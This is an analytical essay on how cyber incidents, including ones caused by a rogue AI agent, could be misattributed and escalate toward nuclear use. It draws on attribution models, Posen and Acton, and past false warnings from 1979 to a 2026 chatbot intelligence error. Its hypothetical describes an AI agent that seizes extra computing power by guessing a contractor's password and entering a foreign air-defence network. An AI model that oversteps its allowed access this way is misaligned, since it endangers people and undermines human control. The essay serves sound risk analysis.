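The probability that A is guilty is calculated by multiplying the prior probability of each explanation by the chance of the evidence if that explanation were true, then dividing A's product by the total. In a crisis, the products are 0.48 for A's guilt and 0.015 and 0.045 for the other two explanations. They add up to 0.54, so the probability that A is guilty is 89 per cent. In calm conditions, the products are 0.18, 0.05 and 0.18, and the probability falls to 44 per cent.

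The evidence fits a rogue AI better than it fits A's government, by three to two, yet in both cases it makes B more suspicious of A. The evidence nearly rules out criminals, so B's suspicion of them shifts to the remaining suspects. In a crisis, most of it shifts to A's government, which B already had in mind.

B must then decide whether to retaliate. Let p be the probability that A is guilty, L the cost of striking an innocent state, and G the cost of leaving a guilty one unanswered. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and holding back has an expected cost of pG, so B should retaliate if

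p > L/(L + G).

If a mistaken strike is four times as bad as an unanswered attack, L is 4, G is 1 and the threshold is 80 per cent. With the same evidence, B retaliates in the crisis but holds back in calm conditions.

If the agent did act alone, B has attacked an innocent state after reasoning correctly from its own beliefs. The dispute is then over whether B's prior was justified. A government in a crisis is more likely to order an attack, so some increase in suspicion is justified, but a crisis does not make software malfunction less often. The calm figures come close to the crisis figures only if A's government becomes about ten times as likely to attack while the likelihood of an attack by the criminals or the AI stays the same. If the crisis only tripled the likelihood that A's government would attack, the same evidence would put the probability of A's guilt at 70 per cent, and B would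 not strike.

In 1998, investigators initially attributed intrusions into US Defense Department networks to Iraq, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and the department discovered them while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the United States went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

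The example leaves out several alternatives to deciding at once, such as waiting for more evidence. Suppose B's intelligence service would intercept an order of this kind three times in ten, and it has intercepted nothing. The probability of A's guilt in the crisis falls only from 89 to 85 per cent, which is still above the threshold. If the service would intercept eight such orders in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to 62 per cent, which is below the threshold, so B holds back. Waiting therefore helps most when a state has good sources inside its rival's government and delay does it little harm.

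B could also choose a smaller response, such as expelling diplomats. This does far less harm than a strike if A turns out to be innocent, so B can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. For a nuclear strike, L would be enormous. If it were 99 times G, the threshold would be 99 per cent, and nothing in the example comes near that. Real officials may not follow such a rule, and some may demand more certainty than it requires.

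### How one suspect shelters the others

Baliga and colleagues studied how uncertainty about attribution affects states' decisions to attack. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. An attacker gains x if he attacks and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender sees only a signal, which stands for everything she knows about the origin of the attack, such as the servers it came from and the style of the code. She gains y by retaliating against the guilty party, but retaliating against an innocent one gives her y − 1, which is a loss.

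She therefore retaliates against a suspect if she thinks the probability that he is guilty is above 1 − y. This is the rule from the grid example with L and G scaled to add up to 1, so a threshold of 80 per cent means y = 0.2.

An attacker compares his gain with the extra retaliation that attacking would bring. He attacks if

x > Σ (πₛ − π₀ₛ) rₛ,

where πₛ is the chance of signal s if he attacks, π₀ₛ is the chance of the same signal if nobody does, and rₛ is the chance that the defender retaliates against him after seeing it. Retaliation that he would have suffered anyway, because of a false alarm, does not deter him.

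The paper's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more. Any attack now seems more likely to be that attacker's work, so the defender retaliates less against the others, and they take advantage of this. The paper's example is the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

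In the model, this spiral stops at a single equilibrium. Suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face just as much retaliation, so they could not all keep using one another's attacks as cover.

Better attribution does not always help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, so any attack containing it is certainly North Korean. But when an alarm points to North Korean servers and the snippet is missing, the Americans suspect a false alarm and retaliate less readily. North Korea's probability of attacking therefore rises, from a quarter to a third with the paper's figures. By the same logic, a test that identified some government-run agents with certainty could make B too hesitant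 when the result was negative.

### An attacker that retaliation cannot deter

Baliga and colleagues' model supports an inference about AI, though they do not discuss it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour. They doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. A much simpler agent might not respond either, if retaliation against A had no bearing on its task.

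In the model, such an attacker has a benefit from attacking, x, that is larger than any punishment, so it strikes whenever it can. If it replaces an ordinary attacker, the main result implies that the others attack at least as often as before. The AI also keeps striking after it becomes notorious, whereas an ordinary attacker would suffer more retaliation and become more selective about when to strike.

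In the calm version of the grid example, B would put the probability of A's guilt at 78 per cent if it ignored the possibility of a rogue AI, and at 44 per cent if it considered it. If B's threshold for retaliating is 75 per cent, that possibility saves A's government from retaliation. If A's leaders know this, they have more reason to attack B's grid on purpose. In the crisis version, the possibility of a rogue AI protects A much less, because it only lowers B's belief in A's guilt from 97 to 89 per cent.

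Once rogue agents are a familiar explanation, B is less likely to blame an innocent government in A for any particular blackout, but there are also more blackouts for which B could blame it. Which effect is larger depends on how often agents cause such incidents and how seriously B takes the possibility that an agent is responsible. The risk to A would be greatest early on, when agents have begun to break into foreign systems but B's leaders still consider the idea far-fetched.

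The inference is limited partly because the model gives the defender someone to punish, whereas B cannot retaliate against an agent without affecting computers in A. Baliga and colleagues also found that the emboldening effect only partly holds if the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. Her best policy is then to respond more forcefully to the most informative signals, and sometimes less forcefully to weak ones. The researchers count the location of the servers used in an attack as a weak signal on its own. B could sensibly commit to reserving its harshest responses for cases with evidence that someone ordered the attack.

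### When blame is worth the trouble

A state that has identified a likely culprit may still prefer to keep quiet. Edwards and colleagues analysed this choice in what they call the blame game. One player decides whether to attack and the victim decides whether to blame him. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt him, and the victim may or may not know which. A victim who does not know gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker, pays C for blaming an invulnerable one and pays n for doing nothing. If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blaming pays when

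v > (C − n)/(g + C).

In the grid case, v must also account for B's doubts about A's guilt, since accusing an innocent government also achieves nothing. With a C of 4, a g of 1 and no penalty for inaction (an n of 0), the threshold is again 80 per cent. If public anger over the blackout raises n to 2, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. B's leaders would then accuse A on evidence they had previously found too weak, even though nobody had learned anything new about who caused the blackout.

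The model also explains why a victim might stay silent about an attack. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible but could do little about it, and an accusation without punishment would have looked weak. In the model, an attacker who is not vulnerable to blame should always attack, and better attribution does not help its victim. A rogue AI that does not care about blame is such an attacker, but the government that B would accuse in its place is vulnerable to blame.

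Blaming a government for what others do from its territory can still work. In 2008 Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, and Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for every attack from there. Edwards and colleagues report that Hamas has usually tried to restrain Islamic Jihad since then. A similar warning from B would give A's government a reason to supervise its AI companies. But it would not help against an agent that the company itself had not noticed, and B would have committed itself to punishing A for that agent's actions. Baliga and colleagues make a related objection to Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal that governments should answer for any cyberattack from their soil. They argue that as deterrence makes real attacks rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining alarms, and the risk of punishing an innocent state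 grows.

Edwards and colleagues also asked when an accident or a third party could end a peace between two states. B has to believe that A was responsible and find it worthwhile to blame A. If B retaliates, A then has to find it worthwhile to hit back. The exchange stops if either condition fails, as it might if A could not tell who had struck it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could in this way act as a firewall against wider escalation. This would protect A and B only if B retaliated in secret. If B had publicly accused A of causing the blackout, and A's own power stations failed the following night, A's leaders would not need forensic evidence to decide that B was responsible.

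## How a limited incident could reach nuclear forces

An exchange of blackouts is far from nuclear war, and neither A nor B would want to escalate that far. The best-developed account of how they might do so anyway dates from the last decade of the Cold War, when the American political scientist Barry Posen studied how a conventional war would affect nearby nuclear forces. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) argues that fighting on land, at sea or in the air could, as a side effect, create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident and even if nobody wanted nuclear war.

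### Posen's theory

A conventional campaign destroys radars, command posts and submarines because they help the enemy fight. Some of them also help the enemy detect a nuclear attack or retaliate after one, so destroying them weakens those abilities even if the attacker does not intend it.

Posen named three causes of inadvertent escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state safer makes its rival feel less safe, because the rival cannot be sure what the step is for. The second is the fog of war. Commanders have poor information about what their own forces are doing and even worse about what the enemy intends, which makes them more afraid of a surprise attack. The third is offensive doctrine. Armed forces like to strike early and deep, which brings them into contact with the systems that a nuclear state most wants to protect.

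One of his cases was NATO's northern flank, which he analysed first in a 1982 article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, and later in a chapter of the book. The Soviet Northern Fleet was based on the Kola Peninsula, close to Norway. Its attack submarines threatened the convoys that would bring American reinforcements across the Atlantic, so in a conventional war NATO had a sound reason to sail north and sink them near their bases. Many Soviet ballistic-missile submarines operated in the same waters. NATO captains could not always tell the two types apart, and Soviet admirals could not tell from their losses which type NATO was hunting. Each missile submarine NATO sank would have reduced the force Moscow relied on to survive a first strike, and Moscow might have concluded that a first strike was coming.

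Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) write in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that an adversary may be unable to tell whether American anti-submarine operations are aimed at its attack submarines or its missile submarines. They expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to make this worse, because a navy can use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk.

The war Posen describes never happened, so his theory rests on analysis of what the forces would have done to each other. It also assumes a large conventional war in which submarines could be sunk, which a blackout would not do. To threaten B's nuclear forces, a rogue AI would have to reach a system where a little interference has a large effect.

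### Shared satellites and networks

Some command, communication and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and many are far from any likely battlefield. Acton (2018) studied these systems in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. American early-warning satellites and radars watch for nuclear attack and also cue the defences against conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space. A Nautilus Institute report, *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, describes American sensors that send missile warnings both to regional commands and to the centres responsible for global warning.

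In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) attributes part of the problem to the United States keeping fewer backups in its nuclear command system after the Cold War to save money. China, Russia and the United States have also all developed plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command systems. He calls the result an "incidental attack", a strike on a system shared by conventional and nuclear forces that is meant to win the conventional war but also weakens the enemy's nuclear command.

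An incidental attack could lead to escalation in three ways:

- The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first. Strategists call this crisis instability. China and Russia have worried about it for a long time.
- The victim takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this misinterpreted warning. China might attack American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional defences, and Washington might think that Beijing was disabling the defences of the American homeland.
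- The victim thinks that it must act now or lose the ability to limit the damage if the war turns nuclear later. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

The second and third can affect a state that is confident its forces would survive. In a later preface, Acton explained that he does not believe the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argued that American leaders plan to limit damage, may not understand how badly the plan would work, and might be reluctant to give up the option. The United States also declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

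An intrusion into a radar station's network is harder to interpret than a bombing of the station, because most cyberattacks begin with the same steps as espionage. The intruder gets in, maps the network and leaves a way to return. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that the network's operator often cannot tell the two apart. The operator's government may therefore mistake espionage for preparation for an attack and strike first.

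Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* why proof that an intruder was only spying would not fully reassure the victim. The intruder could use the same vulnerability for sabotage until someone finds and closes it, and stolen data might reveal where mobile missiles are. The victim would also know that its defences had failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles from satellites generally does not find out during a crisis whether the camouflage worked. A state that expects good hackers to leave no trace could even believe it was under attack without seeing any sign of it.

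### Johnson's update of Posen

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, examines how AI affects each of Posen's three causes. AI could worsen the security dilemma by helping conventional forces find and track a rival's mobile missiles and submarines. A state might buy such tools for a regional war, but its rival would see them as a way to disarm it. The risk of escalation depends on whether the rival believes the tools would work, and Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI.

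Johnson's account of the fog of war again describes officials with too much unreliable information, and adds that public opinion can put pressure on them. After an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, the Chinese government had to censor social media to hold back calls for war with the Philippines. In a nuclear crisis, forged reports of troop movements or a detonation could produce similar calls for war, and a leader who had made public threats would find it harder to back down.

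Johnson worries that rivals have not agreed where cyber weapons, drones and precision missiles belong on the "escalation ladder", Kahn's metaphor for a conflict that intensifies in steps. He adds that leaders take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a regional power defending its regime might accept dangers that its opponent would not.

His argument is theoretical. He says that nobody has tested how disinformation would work during a nuclear crisis, and he lists ways AI could reduce the danger, such as better early warning and help with verifying arms-control agreements. Much of the article concerns AI that armed forces adopt on purpose. His most applicable point for a rogue AI is that when a threatened state reacts, the state that alarmed it may see the reaction as unprovoked hostility.

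### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose countries A and B are already in a standoff over an island. An AI agent belonging to a company in A needs more computing power for a task than the company gave it, so it looks for other machines to use.

1. **The agent gets in.** It guesses a contractor's password and reaches a maintenance network for B's air defences, which also carries data from an early-warning radar. The company could stop the chain here by noticing and shutting the agent down. B could have stopped it by keeping warning data on a separate network, although Acton warns that physical separation is not a complete protection. Every nuclear state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, and these are a possible point of contact between the two sets of networks.

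2. **B finds an intruder and cannot tell what it wants.** Security staff discover copied passwords and an unfamiliar program, which will take days to analyse. That evening the radar feed drops out for ten minutes because of a worn component. Acton expects a state in a crisis to put the worst interpretation on such a failure, and the radar's operators have a motive to blame hackers for a fault they might otherwise have to answer for. A second, independent sensor that shows an empty sky would help a great deal, as would an engineer who finds the component.

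3. **B blames A.** The traffic leads to a company in the country that B is confronting. Good sources inside A's government, or time to wait for more evidence, could still prevent the mistake.

4. **B puts its forces on alert.** Fearing that it is losing its early warning, B moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons and readies its bombers. Acton and colleagues think Russia might do both if its nuclear forces seemed to be in danger. The purpose is to make the weapons harder to destroy. If B has enough missile submarines at sea, it can leave the launchers where they are and repair the network.

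5. **A sees the alert.** A's satellites photograph the launchers on the road. In Posen's northern case, NATO would have known that it was sinking submarines and could have worked out why Moscow was alarmed. A's government knows nothing about the intrusion, so it has no innocent explanation for B's behaviour. A call from B describing what it had found would supply one. B might hesitate to make the call, since it would tell a suspected attacker that B had discovered the malware and how exposed the radar was.

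6. **A takes a closer look.** To find out whether B is about to launch, A's intelligence service breaks into B's nuclear networks. Acton notes that states have strong defensive reasons to watch each other's nuclear forces in a crisis. B is now searching its systems around the clock and finds this second intrusion, which really did come from A's government. Acton recommends that only a head of government should be able to approve such an operation. He also suggests that rivals agree to leave each other's nuclear networks alone. No inspector could verify the agreement, but fear of retaliation in kind might enforce it.

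7. **B's leaders consider using a nuclear weapon.** They have what looks like proof of an attack. Acton thinks that a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons, to terrify its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike. The chain can still end here if B's leaders believe that they can afford to wait.

Neither government wants a war at any point, and the agent has no information showing that it has affected a nuclear system. The incident escalates largely because of the standoff. Without it, B would probably repair the radar, complain to A and send the evidence to prosecutors. The escalation is easiest to stop at B's telephone call, which requires B to give up some secrecy but gives A the one fact it needs.

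Acton considered Cold War fears of a deliberate catalytic attack by China absurd, because China would not have gained from an all-out nuclear war even as a bystander. He thinks cyber operations make inadvertent catalytic war plausible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks in peacetime, and in a crisis with one of them, Washington might blame that country for malware that another had planted. He is undecided about how dangerous this mistake would be. Doubt about the culprit might restrain Washington, but an intrusion, unlike a single stray missile, could look like the start of an all-out attack. A rogue AI agent would be another possible culprit, and no government could speak for it.

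### Automated defences that answer each other

At most steps in the chain above, people had hours or days to respond. Cyber defence is partly automatic because an intruder can do damage before an analyst opens the alert. Most defensive programs act only on their owner's network, where they block an address or disconnect a machine. The danger is greater if a government also lets them act on other people's machines.

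Suppose B's software may disable any server that attacks its air defences. It detects the agent and disables the company's server in A, which also handles schedules for A's navy. The navy's software identifies an attack from a military address in B and disables the machine behind it, which relays radar data. B's software registers the loss of a warning system and moves on to a longer list of targets in A.

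Five minutes later, officials on both sides receive their first reports. A's report begins with B's attack on the company's server, while B's begins with the agent's actions. Both reports are accurate, but each makes the other side appear to have started the conflict. Officials could stop their own software but might not dare to while the other side's is still running.

Something comparable happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Rival armed forces have no common exchange that could impose a pause.

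The likelihood of such an exchange is hard to estimate because governments keep the rules for their cyber defences secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that rival military AI systems will first meet in a real confrontation, and calls miscalculation there "almost certain". That is too strong, because two programs that only block traffic could meet without doing much harm. The risk depends mainly on whether governments allow automatic action outside their own networks, which each can prohibit without the others' agreement.

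Even purely defensive automation can cause trouble if it disconnects a radar to protect it, because this looks like sabotage to the officers who rely on the radar. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list having hours to make decisions among the conditions that helped the superpowers contain their proxy wars. An automated exchange could use up that time before anyone knew a decision was needed.

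Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. This might help A and B compare their records after an automated exchange, but as Horowitz describes it, the agreement would not cover a company's agent.

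### Emergency measures that look like attacks

A government could also alarm its rival by trying to stop a rogue AI. In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined three drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. A government could release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system, shut down the internet, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics over a wide area. He did not find any of them dependable against an AI that had already spread around the world.

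All three resemble acts of war, as the grid case shows if A uses them against its own company's agent:

| What A does | What A intends | What B may see |
|---|---|---|
| Releases software that hunts copies of the agent | To delete the copies wherever they are running | Programs from A breaking into servers in B and deleting files |
| Cuts its networks off from the rest of the world | To keep the agent from spreading | A state closing its defences and going silent before an attack |
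| Explodes a nuclear weapon in space | To disable the machines that run the agent | A missile launch followed by a nuclear explosion and the failure of radios and power grids |

The nuclear option is by far the most dangerous. An electromagnetic pulse that disabled data centres would also damage communications, and a rival would expect a first strike to begin by cutting its communications. Even if A called beforehand, B would have to trust A's account of where the missile was going and what it carried. Shutting down A's own networks would not directly harm anyone in B, but it could make the company's staff and records unreachable just when B wanted an explanation.

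A would have the best chance of being understood if it gave notice before acting and invited B either to watch or to delete the copies on B's own territory. That takes time, and the faster the agent was spreading, the more tempted A would be to act first and explain later. A might also underestimate how threatening it looked if it believed it was saving everyone. However, Vermeer's measures are for an AI that threatens a global catastrophe. No government would consider a nuclear explosion in response to a damaged power grid, and the hunting software is the only one of the three measures that A might plausibly use in a case of that size.

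### Who can launch, and how long they can wait

The first argument against escalation to nuclear use is that humans control the weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. The US Congress called for a human in the loop in the defence authorisation act for 2025. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

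Leaders could break their promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but they have an interest in keeping them. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives, which is why Biden and Xi found it easy to agree. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and that there is no large record of real nuclear attacks on which to train an algorithm.

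This is a strong reply to anyone who expects an AI system to launch the missiles itself. It is much weaker against the chain of events that began with B's radar, because people make every nuclear decision in that chain and the agent only changes what they believe. AI Frontiers accepts this but argues that AI makes a war started by humans more likely, through arms racing, misperception and speed. It notes that leaders have traditionally had fifteen to thirty minutes to assess an incoming strike, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. Human control still helps in one important way, because a person can doubt the evidence, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he reported a false alarm as a malfunction.

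Schelling's remedy, forces that can survive a first strike, is better because it gives leaders less reason to launch when they doubt a warning. The rule for retaliation, p > L/(L + G), also applies to a decision to launch before an attack lands. L is still the harm from striking an innocent state, but p is now the probability that the attack is real and G is what B would lose by waiting. If L is 99 times G, the threshold is again 99 per cent. If B comes to fear losing most of its missiles by waiting, G might become eleven times as large, and the threshold would fall to 90 per cent. If B would lose nothing by waiting, it should never launch on a warning.

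An intrusion into a warning network is dangerous because it can raise both p and G. B thinks an attack is more likely and expects less warning of it. If B has submarines that A cannot find, G stays close to zero whatever happens to the radar. The submarines therefore stop the escalation before its last step and make B less likely to disperse its missiles. They do not prevent the intrusion, the false accusation or an exchange of conventional attacks.

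Horowitz doubts that AI will soon take this protection away. An attacker trying to destroy mobile launchers would have to track all of them at once across a large country, relay their positions and strike before they moved again. Tracking submarines would require huge numbers of quiet sensors with long-lasting batteries and a reliable way to communicate underwater. He predicts that the more confident states are that they could retaliate, the fewer risks they will take with AI in nuclear systems. But he accepts that shared command systems complicate the argument, because a purely conventional conflict could put nuclear systems at risk. Survivable forces protect less well against Acton's misinterpreted warning and damage-limitation window, because neither depends on B fearing that it will be disarmed.

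Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the logic of "use it or lose it". They argue that a state that expects to lose some of its weapons does not gain by starting a nuclear war it would lose. They point out that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing inadvertent nuclear escalation, and suggest that such systems may even help deterrence.

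An attack on a nuclear warning system does not necessarily lead to nuclear use. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, in the middle of a major war, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to think the drones were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If the United States had damaged the same radar, Moscow could have seen the attack as preparation for an American one.

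## False warnings, from 1979 to the Chinese cargo ship of 2026

No government has experienced the whole chain of events that began with B's radar, but officials have experienced parts of it. Several times since the 1960s, a screen or a report has shown them a threat that did not exist. Five of these episodes follow the same pattern.

| Episode | What failed | What officials saw | Time to decide | What stopped it |
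|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, United States | Training data got into a live warning computer | A mass launch of Soviet missiles | Minutes | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| June 1980, United States | A computer chip | Missile counts that kept changing | Minutes | The counts made no sense and the sensors showed nothing |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites registered sunlight as rocket exhaust | One missile, then four more | A few minutes for the duty officer | The officer reported a malfunction |
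| January 1995, Russia | Notice of a rocket launch did not reach radar crews | A rocket that resembled a submarine missile | Probably under ten minutes | Radar showed it flying away from Russia |
| Spring 2026, United States | A chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo | An intelligence report about nuclear components | Not public | Officials checked the report before the boarding |

These cases are the best evidence of how people behave when a warning is wrong and time is short, although none involved a rogue AI and only the last involved any AI.

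### Two American computer errors

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles, as did screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Missile crews went on higher alert. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar operators, none of whom had detected a launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the computer that handled real warnings.

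Three command posts seemed to confirm one another's warnings, but all three got their data from the same computer. Officers found the error by checking the sensors directly. NORAD later built a separate site for tests. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such mistakes.

Early on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more, then none, and later an attack by land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens did not match the Command's, and NORAD's showed no attack. Bomber crews started their engines while officers tried to interpret the numbers. The false warning recurred three days later because engineers had left the equipment running to find the fault.

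Investigators traced the false warning to a 46-cent chip in a device that passed NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning.

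Both errors began with a precaution. The training data was meant to prepare crews for an attack, and the test messages were meant to reveal a broken line. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly that extra safety devices make a system more complicated and can cause accidents that its designers did not foresee.

One of these alarms may have nearly reached the President. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979, but that alarm came during the working morning in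 Washington. The hour fits June 1980 better, and so do the figures, which a chip that turned zeros into twos might have produced.

### Petrov and the five missiles

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko ("eye"), had been operating for only about a year. Its satellites followed long elliptical orbits and watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against the black background of space. The designers hoped this would avoid false signals from the bright surface of the Earth.

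Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer at the system's control centre south of Moscow. Just after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded and his screen showed a missile launch from the United States, a warning the system rated at its highest level of reliability. Within minutes, the screen showed four more launches. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

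Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In interviews years later, he gave several reasons:

- Five missiles were too few. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.
- The system was new and he did not fully trust it.
- Operators who watched the satellite's optical picture could not see a missile.
- Ground radars had not detected anything.

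The last reason was weak when Petrov made his decision, because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. The absence of a radar detection became good evidence only some minutes later. The first reason was stronger but not conclusive, since an attacker might open with a few missiles to destroy the leadership or disable communications. Petrov later described his judgement as a 50-50 guess at best.

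Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up unusually near the autumn equinox, which defeated a design meant to prevent false signals. The Soviet Union later used satellites in another orbit to check the first ones' readings. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. The public learned of the episode in the 1990s, when Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the missile-defence forces, described it.

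Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied command systems, argued that the episode was extremely dangerous because, if Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide and might well have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has doubted that a satellite warning alone would have led to a launch, because Soviet commanders would have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, when a citizens' group honoured Petrov in New York. It said that neither Russia nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system.

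The mission had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but its point about procedure matters. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he controlled what his superiors heard in the first few minutes. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the radars could have detected it for perhaps the second half of the flight. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone had followed procedure, Soviet leaders would have had a frightening wait until the radars showed no missiles.

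The disagreement is therefore about whether Soviet leaders would have waited. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and deeply suspicious of the United States, and nobody can know how he would have reacted to a confirmed report. Even if the Soviets had waited, they might have put their forces on alert and alarmed Washington, as B's alert alarmed A.

### An exercise and a research rocket

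Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The KGB had been running a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and some officials in Moscow may have taken the exercise as cover for one. The Soviet air force put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw evidence of this and advised against raising the American alert in response.

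Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. An American intelligence assessment in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed a war was imminent. A presidential advisory board rejected that conclusion in a 1990 report, which stayed secret until 2015, and said the exercise might have put relations on a hair trigger. Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, takes the war scare seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet commanders understood it was an exercise and did not expect an attack. The alert was an ordinary precaution if Miles is right, but if the board was right, Perroots may have stopped an exchange of alerts by declining to respond to the first one.

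The alarm of 25 January 1995 also started without an instrument failure. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket, but it was bigger than earlier research rockets from the site and looked like a missile from an American submarine. Some Russian officers feared that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind its radars before a larger attack. This possibility weakens Petrov's argument that a real attack would not begin with only a few missiles.

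Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for communicating with commanders, for the first time. The radars had meanwhile shown that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Sceptics point out that much of the story depends on Yeltsin's word, which he gave while his war in Chechnya was going badly. Relations with Washington were also fairly good, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. The failed notification is better established, and a similar failure could happen in the grid case. If A told B's foreign ministry that it was about to release software to hunt a rogue agent, the officers guarding B's networks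 might never hear of it.

### The Chinese cargo ship

Chatbots can now create false alarms at an earlier stage, when analysts turn raw intelligence into reports. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case from that spring in their CNN article of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

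The report began when an analyst in the Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which summarises CNN's article, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

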